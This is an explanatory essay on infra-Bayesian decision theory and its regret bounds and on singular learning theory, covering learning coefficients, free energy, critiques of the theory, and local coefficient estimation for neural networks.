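1. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it has no information on. For all it knows, the inside of every quark contains vast numbers of copies of this same torture.
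2. One more copy therefore adds almost nothing to the total badness.
3. The agent doesn't assume that the quarks contain copies of the child's pleasure, because those would be good.
4. The ice cream therefore counts in full, and the agent accepts the deal.

Suppose one torture is as bad as a million ice creams are good, and badness grows with the square root of the number of copies. If there are already a trillion hidden copies, another one adds the badness of 0.0000005 of a torture, which cancels out the good of half an ice cream. An agent that gets one ice cream in exchange for adding that copy therefore comes out half an ice cream ahead.

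Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's laws allow anything at all to happen somewhere unseen. Physicalism includes this assumption because it gives the theory convenient mathematical properties when an agent refines its picture of the world. Kosoy suspected that those properties matter for learning but didn't know whether they were necessary.

For ordinary infra-Bayesianism, this answer is stronger than it may look, because the agent has a prior over laws and assumes the worst only within each one. If it gives just 1 per cent to a law that rules out hidden copies, the torture counts as a loss of 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 ice creams, and the agent refuses. Matolcsi's argument therefore needs practically every law in the prior to allow the hidden copies. His account of the theory, like several others, described Murphy and the laws without the prior, which makes this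 answer hard to notice.

The objection to physicalism is more serious, because the principle is part of physicalism's mathematics. Kosoy sometimes defended the principle by arguing that the reachable universe is probably finite, so an agent that fills a region with suffering can't fill that region with happiness. Matolcsi pointed out that such an agent would still enslave everyone on Earth if that helped it reach the rest of the universe slightly sooner. Kosoy agreed that the principle was a serious problem, and stressed that nobody was proposing to build a powerful AI on the first philosophical assumptions that came to mind.

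### Regret bounds since 2023

When Matolcsi wrote his posts, Kosoy's first detailed regret bounds were still unpublished. Matolcsi proved only that regret eventually becomes small, not how quickly, because the exact rate made no difference to his examples. The later work begins with *bandits*, problems named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions and sees what each one yields. The bird with three levers faces one. In the infra-Bayesian version, each lever has its own credal set, and Murphy picks a distribution from that set whenever the bird steps on the lever. The bird has a list of possible laws but doesn't know which is true.

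*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gave an algorithm for a family of such problems in which the laws have a linear form. It builds on a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound), which always tries the action with the best optimistic estimate, so the agent either does well or learns that the estimate was wrong. In Kosoy's version, the agent is pessimistic about what Murphy will do under a given law but optimistic about which law is true.

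*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) restates the thesis's result and improves it. If it takes Z numbers to specify a law, the old bound on total regret over T rounds grows roughly as Z²√T and the new one as Z√T. With Z = 10 and a million rounds, that reduces the bound from 100,000 to 10,000, ignoring other factors. The new bound depends on Z and T in the same way as the classical bound for linear bandits, so letting Murphy choose within the law need not slow learning much.

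The method is based partly on an idea from logical induction. The agent uses a simulated prediction market to forecast what each action will lead to. Each law has a bettor that makes money if the law is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor makes money whenever the forecasts overestimate reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep winning, because it would end up with more money than exists, so the forecasts can't make either kind of error for long.

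Appel and Kosoy also state the general form of the one-quarter guarantee. Several laws may be true of the same environment, and an agent with low regret for all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true law guarantees. On the square-free sequence, both "every fourth bit is 0" and "every fourth and ninth bit is 0" are true, so the agent gets at least a third of the bits right. This doesn't answer the complaint about the hot stove, because an agent that is already above the guaranteed level by luck satisfies the bound however often it burns its hand.

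Appel and Kosoy made more progress on the complaint about external results. Researchers interested in several agents learning together had already studied an adversarial learning problem divided into episodes, like a series of games. The best known bound on total regret grew as T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes. Appel and Kosoy reduced this to √T. For a million episodes, that lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, again ignoring other factors. This is an external result by Matolcsi's own definition, because the theory gave a better answer to a question that people outside infra-Bayesianism had asked.

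The new bounds avoid traps by design. Every round or episode offers Murphy the same choices, so no mistake can permanently reduce what the agent can guarantee. On realistic laws, Appel and Kosoy suggest the example of a household robot that can predict objects fairly precisely but can only narrow down what people will do. They don't say which laws the robot would need. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could match its bound for episodes.

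Kosoy and Pathak studied computing time for bandits. In their problem, the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball in ordinary space of any dimension. A law is a set of linear equations that the action and the average outcome must satisfy. The solutions must also cut through the ball of outcomes at a clear angle rather than just graze its surface.

In a simple version of their algorithm, the agent works in blocks, repeating one action n times and averaging the outcomes to reduce noise. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of action and average outcome it believes possible, and enlarges the ellipsoid whenever a block's average falls outside it. Before each block, the agent chooses the action with the best worst case in the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some action, the agent tries that action instead.

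Only a few blocks lead to an enlargement, and each adds at most about n to the regret. In the other blocks, the remaining noise adds about 1/√n per round. Total regret is therefore roughly n + T/√n, which is smallest, up to a constant, when n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the agent uses blocks of 10,000 rounds and has a regret of around 20,000, before constants and logarithms. A refined version reduces the growth of regret to about √T and runs in polynomial time.

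This is the first real answer to Matolcsi's complaint that infra-Bayesianism hadn't tried to make its ideal agents computable, but it covers a narrow case. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve them in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. If small extensions of a bandit problem are that hard, Matolcsi had good reason to doubt that an agent could handle a rich set of laws. But hardness proofs concern the worst cases, so they don't rule out Kosoy's hope that the laws of the actual world are easier to learn.

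## What does singular learning theory say beyond "flat solutions are simpler"?

Kosoy expects the success of deep learning to have a mathematical explanation. Many researchers already explain it informally by saying that training tends to end in flat regions, where small changes to a network's parameters hardly affect its performance, and that flat solutions are simple ones that also work on new data. Singular learning theory is more precise than this, although people often summarise it in much the same way. Watanabe's theorems concern a particular kind of flatness and quantify how strongly it influences a Bayesian learner's choice between solutions.

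### Regular and singular models

A statistical model turns each setting of its parameters into a probability distribution. For example, a straight line with some noise has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, and predicts a range of likely y values for each x. The model's *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually happened, so a lower loss means better predictions.

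In an AXRP interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet gave two conditions for a *regular* model. Different parameters must give different distributions, and an infinitesimal change to the parameters, in any direction, must change the distribution. The straight line meets both conditions. A model that fails either one is *singular*.

Neural networks fail both. If a hidden unit's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any values without changing the network's predictions. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling such a unit's input weights and halving its output weights also leaves the predictions unchanged. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, gives this failure as a key reason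 classical statistics often can't explain modern networks.

The doubling trick works at any setting of the network's parameters, and Murfet called symmetries like it "boring". If these were the only symmetries, a statistician could remove the redundant parameters and largely return to the classical theory. But the freedom that comes with a zero output weight exists only at some settings. Some solutions therefore leave the parameters more room to vary than others, and Watanabe's theory measures that room.

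### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over the parameters and updates it on n data points to get a *posterior*. To find how much posterior probability a region W of parameters receives, one adds up, over the whole region, the prior density φ(w) times the probability that w gave to the data. The *free energy* of the region, a name borrowed from physics, is minus the logarithm of that total:

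Fₙ(W) = −log ∫ φ(w) e^(−nLₙ(w)) dw, integrated over W,

where Lₙ(w) is the loss on the n data points. Lower free energy means higher posterior probability, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. When one region has more posterior probability than another, statisticians say the posterior prefers it.

Watanabe's formula states that, to leading order as n grows,

Fₙ(W) ≈ nL + λ log n.

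Here L is the loss of the best parameter in the region, the logarithm is natural, and λ is the *learning coefficient*. The term nL penalises inaccuracy and λ log n penalises complexity.

For a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have long used to compare models. In *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, Carroll applies it to 61 noisy points from a parabola. A parabola gets the best (lowest) score, 62.8, compared with 63.1 for a straight line and 64.8 for a cubic. The cubic fits very slightly better than the parabola, but its extra parameter adds half of log 61, or about 2.1, to its score.

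In a regular model every region has the same λ, so trading accuracy for simplicity requires switching to another model. In a singular model λ is at most d/2 and can differ between regions, so the posterior can concentrate in a simpler but less accurate region of the same network's parameter space.

### Defining the coefficient by volume

Take all the parameters in a region whose loss is within ε of the best, and let V(ε) be their volume, weighted by the prior. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε). The learning coefficient is the power of ε that governs how fast:

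λ = the limit of log V(ε) / log ε as ε approaches zero.

The log n comes from the volume of parameters that fit the data almost as well as the best one. After n data points, the posterior density of a parameter whose loss is ε above the best has been multiplied by roughly e^(−nε). This factor is close to 1 when ε is well below 1/n and close to zero when ε is well above it. Only parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the best therefore keep much of their density. Their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n.

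Three tiny models show what the definition measures. Suppose the right prediction is always 0 and the loss exceeds its minimum by the square of the model's prediction.

- **The model predicts w.** The loss is w², and it stays below ε for w between −√ε and √ε. Dividing ε by 10,000 divides this length by 100, so λ = 1/2. This is a regular model with one parameter.
- **The model predicts w².** The loss is w⁴. Dividing ε by 10,000 now divides the length by only 10, so λ = 1/4.
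- **The model predicts a × b.** This is a miniature neural network with one input weight and one output weight. The loss is a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best parameters form two lines that cross. If both weights run from −1 to 1, the area with loss below ε is 4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The logarithm changes so slowly that √ε sets the rate in the limit, and λ = 1/2. Counting parameters would give 2/2, or 1.

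The extra logarithm in the last example also appears in the free energy as the term −log log n. With a million data points, this term lowers the free energy by about 2.6, while ½ log n raises it by 6.9. Watanabe's fuller formula includes a similar term, whose size depends on a whole number called the *multiplicity*.

### Why counting flat directions fails

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* introduces the theory with a simplified definition of effective dimension, the number of parameters minus the number of flat directions. Under this definition, a network with ten parameters has an effective dimension of nine along a valley where the loss is constant, and eight where two such valleys cross, because one can move in two directions there without changing the loss.

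The volume definition also gives nine at the crossing. Suppose the loss is the sum of eight squares plus a²b². Each square contributes 1/2 to the coefficient and the crossing pair contributes 1/2, for a total of 4.5, which is half of nine. As Filan pointed out while interviewing Murfet, one can move along either valley from the crossing, but not along both at once. The log log n term does give the posterior a bonus at the crossing, but it's much smaller than the bonus for a whole free parameter.

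If the curvature of the loss (its second derivative) is zero, a researcher knows that the classical formula has failed, but not what the right coefficient is. Curvature is zero at the bottom of w⁴, w⁶ and w¹⁰⁰, whose coefficients are 1/4, 1/6 and 1/100. It's also zero in every direction at the point where the two zero-loss lines of a²b² cross, where the coefficient is 1/2.

"Broad" is also a poor substitute for the coefficient. The valley 0.0001w² is very broad, but its coefficient is still 1/2, because a constant factor doesn't affect the rate at which volume shrinks. The valley w⁴ has a lower coefficient, yet 0.0001w² contains more of the nearly optimal parameters until ε falls to about one hundred-millionth. If both valleys have the same minimum loss and the prior is equally dense across them, the posterior puts more weight on the broad one until there are roughly a hundred million data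 points. So the slogan about broad valleys can be right for any dataset one actually has, even though the coefficient determines which valley gets more weight as the data keeps growing.

Hoogland (2023), in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, says that generalisation is "not just a question of broad basins", but later apologises for being so hard on curvature. He expects small curvatures to be a useful guide to how well a particular model generalises, though less useful than curvatures of exactly zero. He concludes that singular learning theory mostly answers a different question, about models on average.

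### Does the theory need continuous parameters?

A reader of *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* asked why the theory needed so much mathematics, and whether it added anything to a simple counting argument. Computers store parameters as finitely many bits, so one can count how many settings of those bits produce each function. A function produced by more settings is more likely to turn up, which the reader thought was enough to give a preference for simple functions.

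Singular learning theory predicts that, with continuous parameters, a simpler solution's advantage over an equally accurate rival grows with the amount of data. "Flat solutions are simpler" doesn't include this prediction. In the bit-counting version, the advantage is a fixed factor, so a function with a thousand times as many settings as an equally accurate rival stays a thousand times as probable however much data arrives. With continuous parameters, a region whose coefficient is lower by 1/4 gains a factor of n^(1/4), which is about 3 with a hundred data points and about 32 with a million. The growth stops only when 1/n becomes too fine for the stored numbers to represent.

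In this theory, a "simpler" solution isn't always one with a shorter description. In the cases closest to regular models, the coefficient is half the number of parameters that one has to specify, which resembles the length of a description, but Murfet told Filan that in general it is "not description length". He gave the example of short instructions so fragile that nobody can carry them out reliably. A longer set that tolerates mistakes may have a lower coefficient, because more of the nearby parameters still work. He and his student Will Troiani had studied Turing machines (idealised computers) run in a slightly random way, and found a provable preference for programs that tolerate certain errors. Murfet speculated that this might be why some language models have backup components that take over when another fails, but stressed that the setting wasn't meant as a direct model of neural networks.

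### A jump in the posterior

Because nL grows faster than λ log n, the posterior always gives the more accurate solution more probability once n is large enough. At smaller n, a less accurate solution can have more probability if its coefficient is low enough. Suppose region A has a loss 0.01 higher than region B and a coefficient lower by 5. Ignoring smaller terms, the posterior gives A more probability as long as 0.01n is less than 5 log n.

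| Data points | Cost of A's extra loss | Cost of B's extra complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for A |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for A |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | even |
| 4,500 | 45.0 | 42.1 | 19 to 1 for B |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for B |

A has the most posterior probability after 4,000 data points but almost none after 5,000. A regular model's posterior typically narrows around one point as data accumulates, but here it moves to a different part of parameter space, where the network may solve the problem in another way. Murfet calls this a *Bayesian phase transition* in the number of samples.

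The figure of 4,170 is approximate because the formula leaves out constants, including each region's prior probability. If those constants favoured A by another 10 (a factor of about 22,000 in probability), the switch would come about 1,100 data points later.

The constants matter even more in Carroll's example, which has one parameter and two valleys, one more accurate than the other by 0.1. He gives the accurate valley a coefficient of 1/2 and the other 1/4, and an animation shows the posterior switching to the accurate valley at about 17 data points. But 0.1n is greater than ¼ log n for every n, so the two-term formula predicts no switch. Carroll calculated the free energies numerically, so the switch is real, but it depends on the constants. Raising the floor of the less accurate valley also left its lowest point slightly curved, so strictly speaking its coefficient is 1/2 too.

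Carroll tells readers not to take the example too literally and admits in a footnote that the formulas aren't adequate for so little data. Someone who only watches the animation will still think they have seen the formula at work. An example with larger numbers, like the one in the table, avoids this problem.

### What the coefficient says about new data

Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data is approximately

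L + λ/n.

With 10,000 data points, lowering the learning coefficient from 50 to 45 reduces the expected loss on new data from L + 0.005 to L + 0.0045. This result applies to a learner that averages the predictions of all parameters, weighted by their posterior probability, which nobody can do for a large network.

Carroll concludes in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* that a singular model will always generalise better than a regular one with the same number of parameters. He leaves out the condition that both models must have the same L. A singular model that can't represent the pattern in the data will do worse however low its λ is. Even when L is the same, the theorem doesn't rule out a tie, because λ can equal d/2. A few lines later, he qualifies "This is why neural networks can generalise well!" with "...sort of", since the result is about Bayesian learning and engineers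 train networks differently.

Some readers also thought the theory's advocates made classical statistics look weaker than it is. One commenter on *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* pointed out that the VC dimension, an important classical measure, depends on how many different behaviours a model can produce rather than how many parameters it has, so redundant parameters don't increase it. The commenter agreed that VC theory still doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. The criticism that classical theory relies on counting parameters is therefore fair to the Bayesian information criterion but not to classical theory as a whole.

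### Four explanations compared

The four best-known explanations differ most in how they treat the coefficient. The table compares Carroll's sequence, Hoogland's post, Murfet's interview and Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024).

| Explainer | Free energy formula | Learning coefficient | Jumps in the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll | stated with conditions | defined by volume, with worked cases | worked example |
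| Hoogland | stated | described as effective dimension | explained through physics |
| Järviniemi | named only | defined by volume | illustrated with graphs |
| Murfet | given in words | calculated for sums of squares | explained in words |

Carroll keeps by far the most. His version of the formula covers the case where no parameter matches the truth exactly, a form of non-realizability, and in that case it needs a condition called *relatively finite variance*. The condition compares the log-probabilities that each parameter gives to individual data points with those of a best parameter. The parameter's average loss must exceed the best by at least some fixed multiple of the average squared difference between these log-probabilities. Roughly, a parameter can't make very different predictions from the best one and still be almost as good. The formula also requires a best parameter inside the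 region, not on its edge.

However, Carroll's full formula seems to contain a mistake. Besides the two leading terms, it has a random term that grows like the square root of log n. That term appears to belong to a related theorem of Watanabe's about estimating the free energy from samples. The free energy itself has a log log n term instead, which Hoogland and Murfet both mention. The mistake doesn't affect how Carroll uses the two leading terms, but a reader who tried to refine the estimate would add the wrong correction.

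Hoogland's post conveys why the subject excites people and explains well which symmetries matter. But it calls the coefficient a measure of how "bad" a singularity is, or of the effective dimension near it, and doesn't give a rule for calculating it. Hoogland also writes that more complex singularities make for simpler functions, so as data accumulates and the learner moves to more complicated solutions, the singularities get simpler. This vocabulary can confuse readers, and someone who remembers only that "complexity increases" could easily think it's the singularities that get more complex.

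He also sets aside some of the conditions. The theorems assume that the loss is *analytic*, which means that a power series reproduces it exactly near any point. ReLU networks don't satisfy this because a ReLU unit's output has a corner at zero. Hoogland dismisses this objection with "Idk man, seems unimportant." Watanabe has since proved an upper bound on the free energy of ReLU networks. It replaces the coefficient with the size of the smallest network that can represent the function. So Hoogland was partly right, but a bound is weaker than the original formula. He is more cautious about realizability, which he assumes in his presentation but says real systems never satisfy.

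Järviniemi's short dialogue lets the reader make the central mistake. Alice, who is new to the subject, argues that the second derivatives at the bottom of a valley are very unlikely to be exactly zero, so the valley must look like a parabola in many dimensions. She correctly calculates that the volume of such a valley shrinks as ε^(d/2). Bob then asks whether she knows what "singular" stands for. A reader who has done the calculation for a parabola can probably repeat it for w⁴, so the dialogue prepares readers for a new case better than Hoogland's longer post does.

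The dialogue doesn't state the formula, though, and Bob's claim that a smaller coefficient makes the posterior larger, "exponentially so", could mislead. Lowering the coefficient by 5 multiplies the posterior by n⁵, which is 10²⁰ with 10,000 data points. This effect is exponential in the coefficient but only a power of n. The effect of a difference in loss is exponential in n, so with enough data the more accurate solution has the larger posterior. Bob describes the outcome of the jumps correctly, but without the formula a reader can't tell why they always go toward greater accuracy.

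Murfet, explaining the theory aloud, compared a loss made of ten squares, with a coefficient of 10/2, to a solution that uses only eight squares and has a coefficient of 8/2. He warned at once that this was not how the coefficient is defined. Taking half the number of squares as the definition gives the right answer for all regular cases and for those with completely free parameters, but not for w⁴, whose coefficient is 1/4. Murfet was more careful about the formula itself than most written accounts are. He noted that the theory doesn't fix the lower-order terms, and that the constant term was large enough to matter in his group's experiments on a toy network.

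*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents the theory to an AI safety audience with very little mathematics, starting from the history of steam engines. It may suit people who want to know why the theory could be useful, but they will need something like Järviniemi's dialogue to learn the theory itself.

### Can one skip the algebraic geometry?

*Singular learning theory for dummies*, an explanation of Hoogland's explanation, grades its mathematics by difficulty and ranks as hardest the parts that its author and readers must "blindly believe". Reasoning about volume lets a reader take less on faith. For a loss that is a product of even powers, each parameter with exponent k gives a candidate coefficient of 1/k, and the smallest candidate is the actual coefficient. For a²b⁶, the candidates are 1/2 and 1/6, so the coefficient is 1/6.

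Most losses aren't products of powers. Suppose a model with parameters x and y predicts y² − x³, so its loss is (y² − x³)². The best parameters form a curve with a cusp, a sharp point, at the origin. Near any other point on the curve, the area where the loss is below ε shrinks by a factor of 64 when ε is divided by 4,096, as it would for w². Around the cusp, the factor approaches only 32, which makes the coefficient 5/12 instead of 1/2. Neither the curvature nor the number of free directions reflects this difference.

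The theorem called *resolution of singularities* covers all such cases. It guarantees new coordinates in which the loss is, near each point, a product of powers times a factor that doesn't affect the coefficient. We can then calculate the coefficient from the exponents and from how the change of coordinates stretches volume. Watanabe needed the theorem to prove that volume always shrinks at a definite rate and that the free energy formula holds even with noisy data. The short argument above, from volume to λ log n, assumes the definite rate and ignores the noise.

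A reader can therefore understand the coefficient, calculate it in easy cases and use it to compare solutions without the theorem. With two or three parameters, one could estimate it by scattering random points and counting how many fall below each level of loss. Exact values are much harder to calculate for realistic models. Murfet recalled that theorists used to need about one PhD student per model, and he finds it hard to draw intuition from resolution of singularities. He and his colleagues are working on an alternative based on *jet schemes*, another construction from algebraic geometry, which he says has more of a sense of motion.

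Readers who skip the geometry miss the proof, but they still get most of what the theorem says. Applying the theorems to alignment is a larger risk, and Carroll called that part speculative. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) warns that the predictions apply straightforwardly only at the global minimum of the loss, which real networks may never reach.

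## Which assumption links singular learning theory to real neural networks?

Two days after Carroll published the first instalment of his sequence in June 2023, Ege Erdil turned a comment on it into a post, *My impression of singular learning theory*. Erdil thought that counting parameter settings might do the same job as Watanabe's theorems. In the post, he sets out the count and asks what the theory adds to it. Five months later, Joar Skalse also ended up counting parameter settings in a separate post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*.

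Watanabe's theorems describe an ideal Bayesian learner with unlimited data. To apply them to real networks, one has to assume that ordinary training behaves like Bayesian updating and that real datasets are large enough for the formulas to hold. To explain why networks do well on new data, one also has to assume that the functions with low learning coefficients are the right ones.

### What the count leaves out

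Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network by repeatedly changing its parameters a little to reduce the loss on a small random batch of data. Erdil treats this as a random walk over parameter settings, with an exponential penalty that makes visits to a setting rarer the higher its loss. The chance of ending up with a particular function is then the share of settings that produce it, multiplied by the penalty for its loss. A function that leaves most of the network's bits free to vary has a large share and is probably simple. Erdil added that engineers had been storing parameters with fewer and fewer digits, which should have made networks generalise worse if continuous parameters were essential.

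A commenter answered with the model that predicts a × b when the correct prediction is 0. All its best settings give the same function, so the count can't distinguish between them, but Watanabe's theory picks out the point where the two lines of best settings cross. Erdil replied that a coarse grid shows this too, because far more of the grid points around the crossing have products that round to zero. He also asked why it matters which setting the learner finds if the function is the same. The commenter suggested that it matters when training stops early. A learner that stops at (0.1, 0.1), near the crossing, predicts 0.01, while one that stops at (0.1, 1) predicts 0.1.

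So the theory does add something, but Erdil's doubt about whether it improves anyone's predictions about real networks was reasonable.

### A polynomial learner with the wrong preferences

Skalse started from a puzzle. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually reads new digits well. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should do terribly. Redundant parameters don't explain the difference, because the same network can often learn the training images correctly while giving random answers on the test images. It could have learned a bad function and didn't. (A commenter pointed out that polynomials often start improving again if one keeps adding terms, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks.)

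According to singular learning theory, the posterior favours low learning coefficients. Skalse objected that the theorems do not imply that a function with a low coefficient is simple in the ordinary sense. Watanabe's result guarantees good performance on new data relative to the learner's own prior, which helps only if that prior suits the world.

Skalse's counterexample has 15 parameters and learns polynomials up to degree four. One coefficient is a single parameter, another is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five. The only data point is x = 1, y = 1, which the constant 1 and x⁴ both fit perfectly. After a commenter noticed that the products were the wrong way round, Skalse rearranged them so that a complicated solution like x⁴ would seem to leave more directions free.

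This example doesn't work under the volume definition. A product that must equal 0 adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient however many parameters it contains, as a²b² does. A product that must equal 1 also adds 1/2. Once the data determine the whole polynomial, every polynomial therefore has a learning coefficient of 5/2, and the products affect only the smaller log log n term. Murfet said in the comments that he wasn't sure which solution had the lower coefficient, but he accepted that some model of the kind Skalse wanted must exist.

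A model with two parameters, a and b, that predicts a³ + bx⁴ is one example. If the truth is the constant 1, then a must be 1 and b must be 0, and each parameter adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, which is therefore 1. If the truth is x⁴, then a must be 0 and b must be 1. The loss rises only as a⁶ when a moves away from 0, so a adds 1/6 while b still adds 1/2, and the coefficient is 2/3. So x⁴ is easier for this model to learn than the constant 1, and all of Watanabe's theorems apply to the model.

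### Two puzzles under one name

In his reply, Murfet separated two questions that people call the puzzle of generalisation. The first is how a model with far too many parameters can do well on new data, when classical formulas penalise every parameter. He thought the theory came close to answering this, subject to questions about gradient descent, unlimited data and some technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on the data people give them. Any answer has to mention something specific to neural networks, and he said the existing results were far from providing one. Skalse answered that this was exactly the criticism, and that Murfet had put it better.

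Watanabe's formula still narrows the second question to why neural networks have both a low best loss and a low learning coefficient on natural data. (For a learner that uses one random draw from the posterior, a quantity called the singular fluctuation also has to be low.) Murfet thought this reduction was valuable. Skalse agreed that it wasn't trivial, but expected more from studying the *parameter-function map*, the rule by which an architecture turns parameters into functions.

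Hoogland thought the polynomial was a special case because its redundancy is about the same at every setting. A neural network's redundancy depends on the function it computes. The graph of a small ReLU network is made of straight pieces, and when two neighbouring pieces line up, the corner between them can slide along the line without changing the function. Functions with fewer real corners leave more corners free to slide. Another commenter gave a similar argument about a network with four hidden units trained on data generated by a three-unit network. The spare unit creates extra freedom, so the larger network learns this data more easily than data that needs all four units.

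Skalse agreed that low learning coefficients probably go with simplicity in neural networks, but insisted that this was an extra assumption. The argument also assumes that small networks are a good match for whatever produces real data. Skalse's point seems logically right to me, and no one in the discussion derived either claim from Watanabe's theorems.

Skalse's preferred explanation has a similar gap. It holds that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that SGD roughly samples from the settings that fit the data. A commenter showed that *any* learner with a simple parameter-function map, including polynomial fitting, must give complicated functions a low prior probability. This general argument doesn't explain why neural networks give a reasonable probability to so many of the simple functions that matter.

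In this case, explaining the theory did expose an assumption. Carroll had titled a post "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor", and Hoogland had drawn a chain of arrows from complex singularities to better generalisation. Murfet defended both posts as correct in context, but he had met people, at a workshop in Berkeley and elsewhere, who believed the theory had solved the second puzzle. He accepted that the messaging was misleading some readers and called that a disservice to the research. Carroll replied that hardly anyone had heard of the theory when he wrote, so he had tried to attract attention first and left the caveats for later. He also suggested retitling the criticism so that it targeted the theory's proponents, since Watanabe had never made these claims about deep learning.

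Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested beginning an introduction with a table of "what we want" and "what SLT currently says". Such a table would have helped. The published summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk still begins with the claim that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

### Gradient descent and the posterior

Specialists had pointed out the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian learning from the start. Carroll mentions it in his introduction, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) says only that Bayesian learning is currently the best understood way of learning with singular models.

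Outsiders tend to object first that neural networks are trained with SGD rather than Bayesian sampling. Skalse didn't think this objection was serious, because experiments suggested that SGD finds a given function about as often as Bayesian sampling would. Murfet considered the gap larger than Skalse did. Another commenter argued that the two processes differ greatly, citing networks trained to add numbers on a clock face, which sometimes memorise the examples even though a general solution exists. Skalse pointed out that memorisation also has some probability under the Bayesian posterior, so one would have to compare how often each process produces it.

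Erdil tried a numerical test. If SGD is a random walk whose resting distribution matches the posterior, then the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, should be roughly

2 × (number of parameters) × (batch size) / (amount of data).

For a model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion words in batches of a million, this gives a rate of about 100,000, while engineers use rates far below 1. Erdil called it "a pretty bad prediction" and concluded that the argument was missing something important. One possible explanation, already raised in the comments, is that the random-walk argument assumes the noise in SGD is equally strong everywhere, when in practice it varies.

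Training also stops long before a random walk would converge. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) discusses an argument that this makes a network behave as if it were more singular than it is. After a limited number of steps, many functions have about the same loss, which creates "pseudo-singularities" that would disappear with further training. If the argument is right, part of the simplicity of real networks comes from stopping early, which Watanabe's theorems don't describe. According to the post, this process would probably be very hard to model except in simple cases. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) attempts a general account, in which SGD has fractal dynamics and resembles Bayesian learning but isn't identical to it.

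### How much data is enough?

Skalse's stronger complaint about the limit of unlimited data was that a network's success there needs no explanation. By a classical theorem, a learner that minimises its training errors will come close to the best function it can represent once the number of examples is large compared with its VC dimension. The mystery is why networks do well with far fewer examples. A commenter objected that the classical guarantees are far too loose to describe real networks, and Skalse agreed that they apply only when there is enough data to override the learner's bias towards some functions over others.

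The model that predicts a × b shows how much data it can take to get close to the limit. Suppose both weights range from −1 to 1, and a setting is nearly optimal if its loss is below 1/n for n data points. With a million data points, both weights are within 0.1 of zero in only about 42 per cent of the nearly optimal area. With a trillion, they are in 69 per cent. This share approaches 100 per cent as the data grows, but a learner with a realistic amount of data could easily be on the lines away from the crossing.

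If the loss isn't analytic, the region around the crossing may never make up most of the nearly optimal area. For example, if the loss is the distance to the nearer of the two lines, that region's share stays at about 10 per cent, however much data arrives. Skalse used a loss of this general kind to argue that one can't expect to understand a ReLU network by studying a few very singular points.

Murfet regarded how much data the free energy formula needs as an empirical question, "not something that is settled at the blackboard". The formula had worked surprisingly well with little data in a toy network, and he left open whether it would be useful for language models. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* is more pessimistic. It accepts that the formula becomes exact with enough data, but warns that for a fixed dataset the error may grow exponentially with the number of parameters.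 It adds that the exact result requires an exact singularity. If a valley's floor is only almost flat, enough data will reveal the slope, and the coefficient that describes the network at realistic scales then differs from the one in the theorem.

### Estimating the coefficient near a trained network

These arguments can't go much further without measurements. Researchers rarely have access to the global minimum that Watanabe's coefficient describes, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore applied the volume definition to a small ball around one trained setting, w*, which has to be the lowest point in the ball. They estimate this *local learning coefficient* in three steps:

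1. Record the trained network's loss at w*.
2. Take many small steps starting from w*. Each step combines a push towards lower loss on a random batch, a pull back towards w*, and some random noise. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).
3. Average the loss over the settings visited, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by n/log n.

With a million data points, n/log n is about 72,400. If the average loss during the walk is 0.01 above the loss at w*, the estimate is 724. The method works because the noise has a known strength. If the loss rises as w² in some direction, that direction adds (log n)/(2n) to the average loss. A direction in which it rises as w⁴ adds half as much, and a free direction adds nothing. Multiplying these amounts by n/log n gives each direction's contribution to the coefficient, which is 1/2, 1/4 or 0.

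Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear units. Such a network only multiplies its input by a matrix, but its parameters are highly redundant, and there is a formula for its coefficient. The estimates matched the formula in networks of up to 100 million parameters. When they then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with a lower estimated coefficient and higher accuracy on test images, even where the training loss had fallen to zero.

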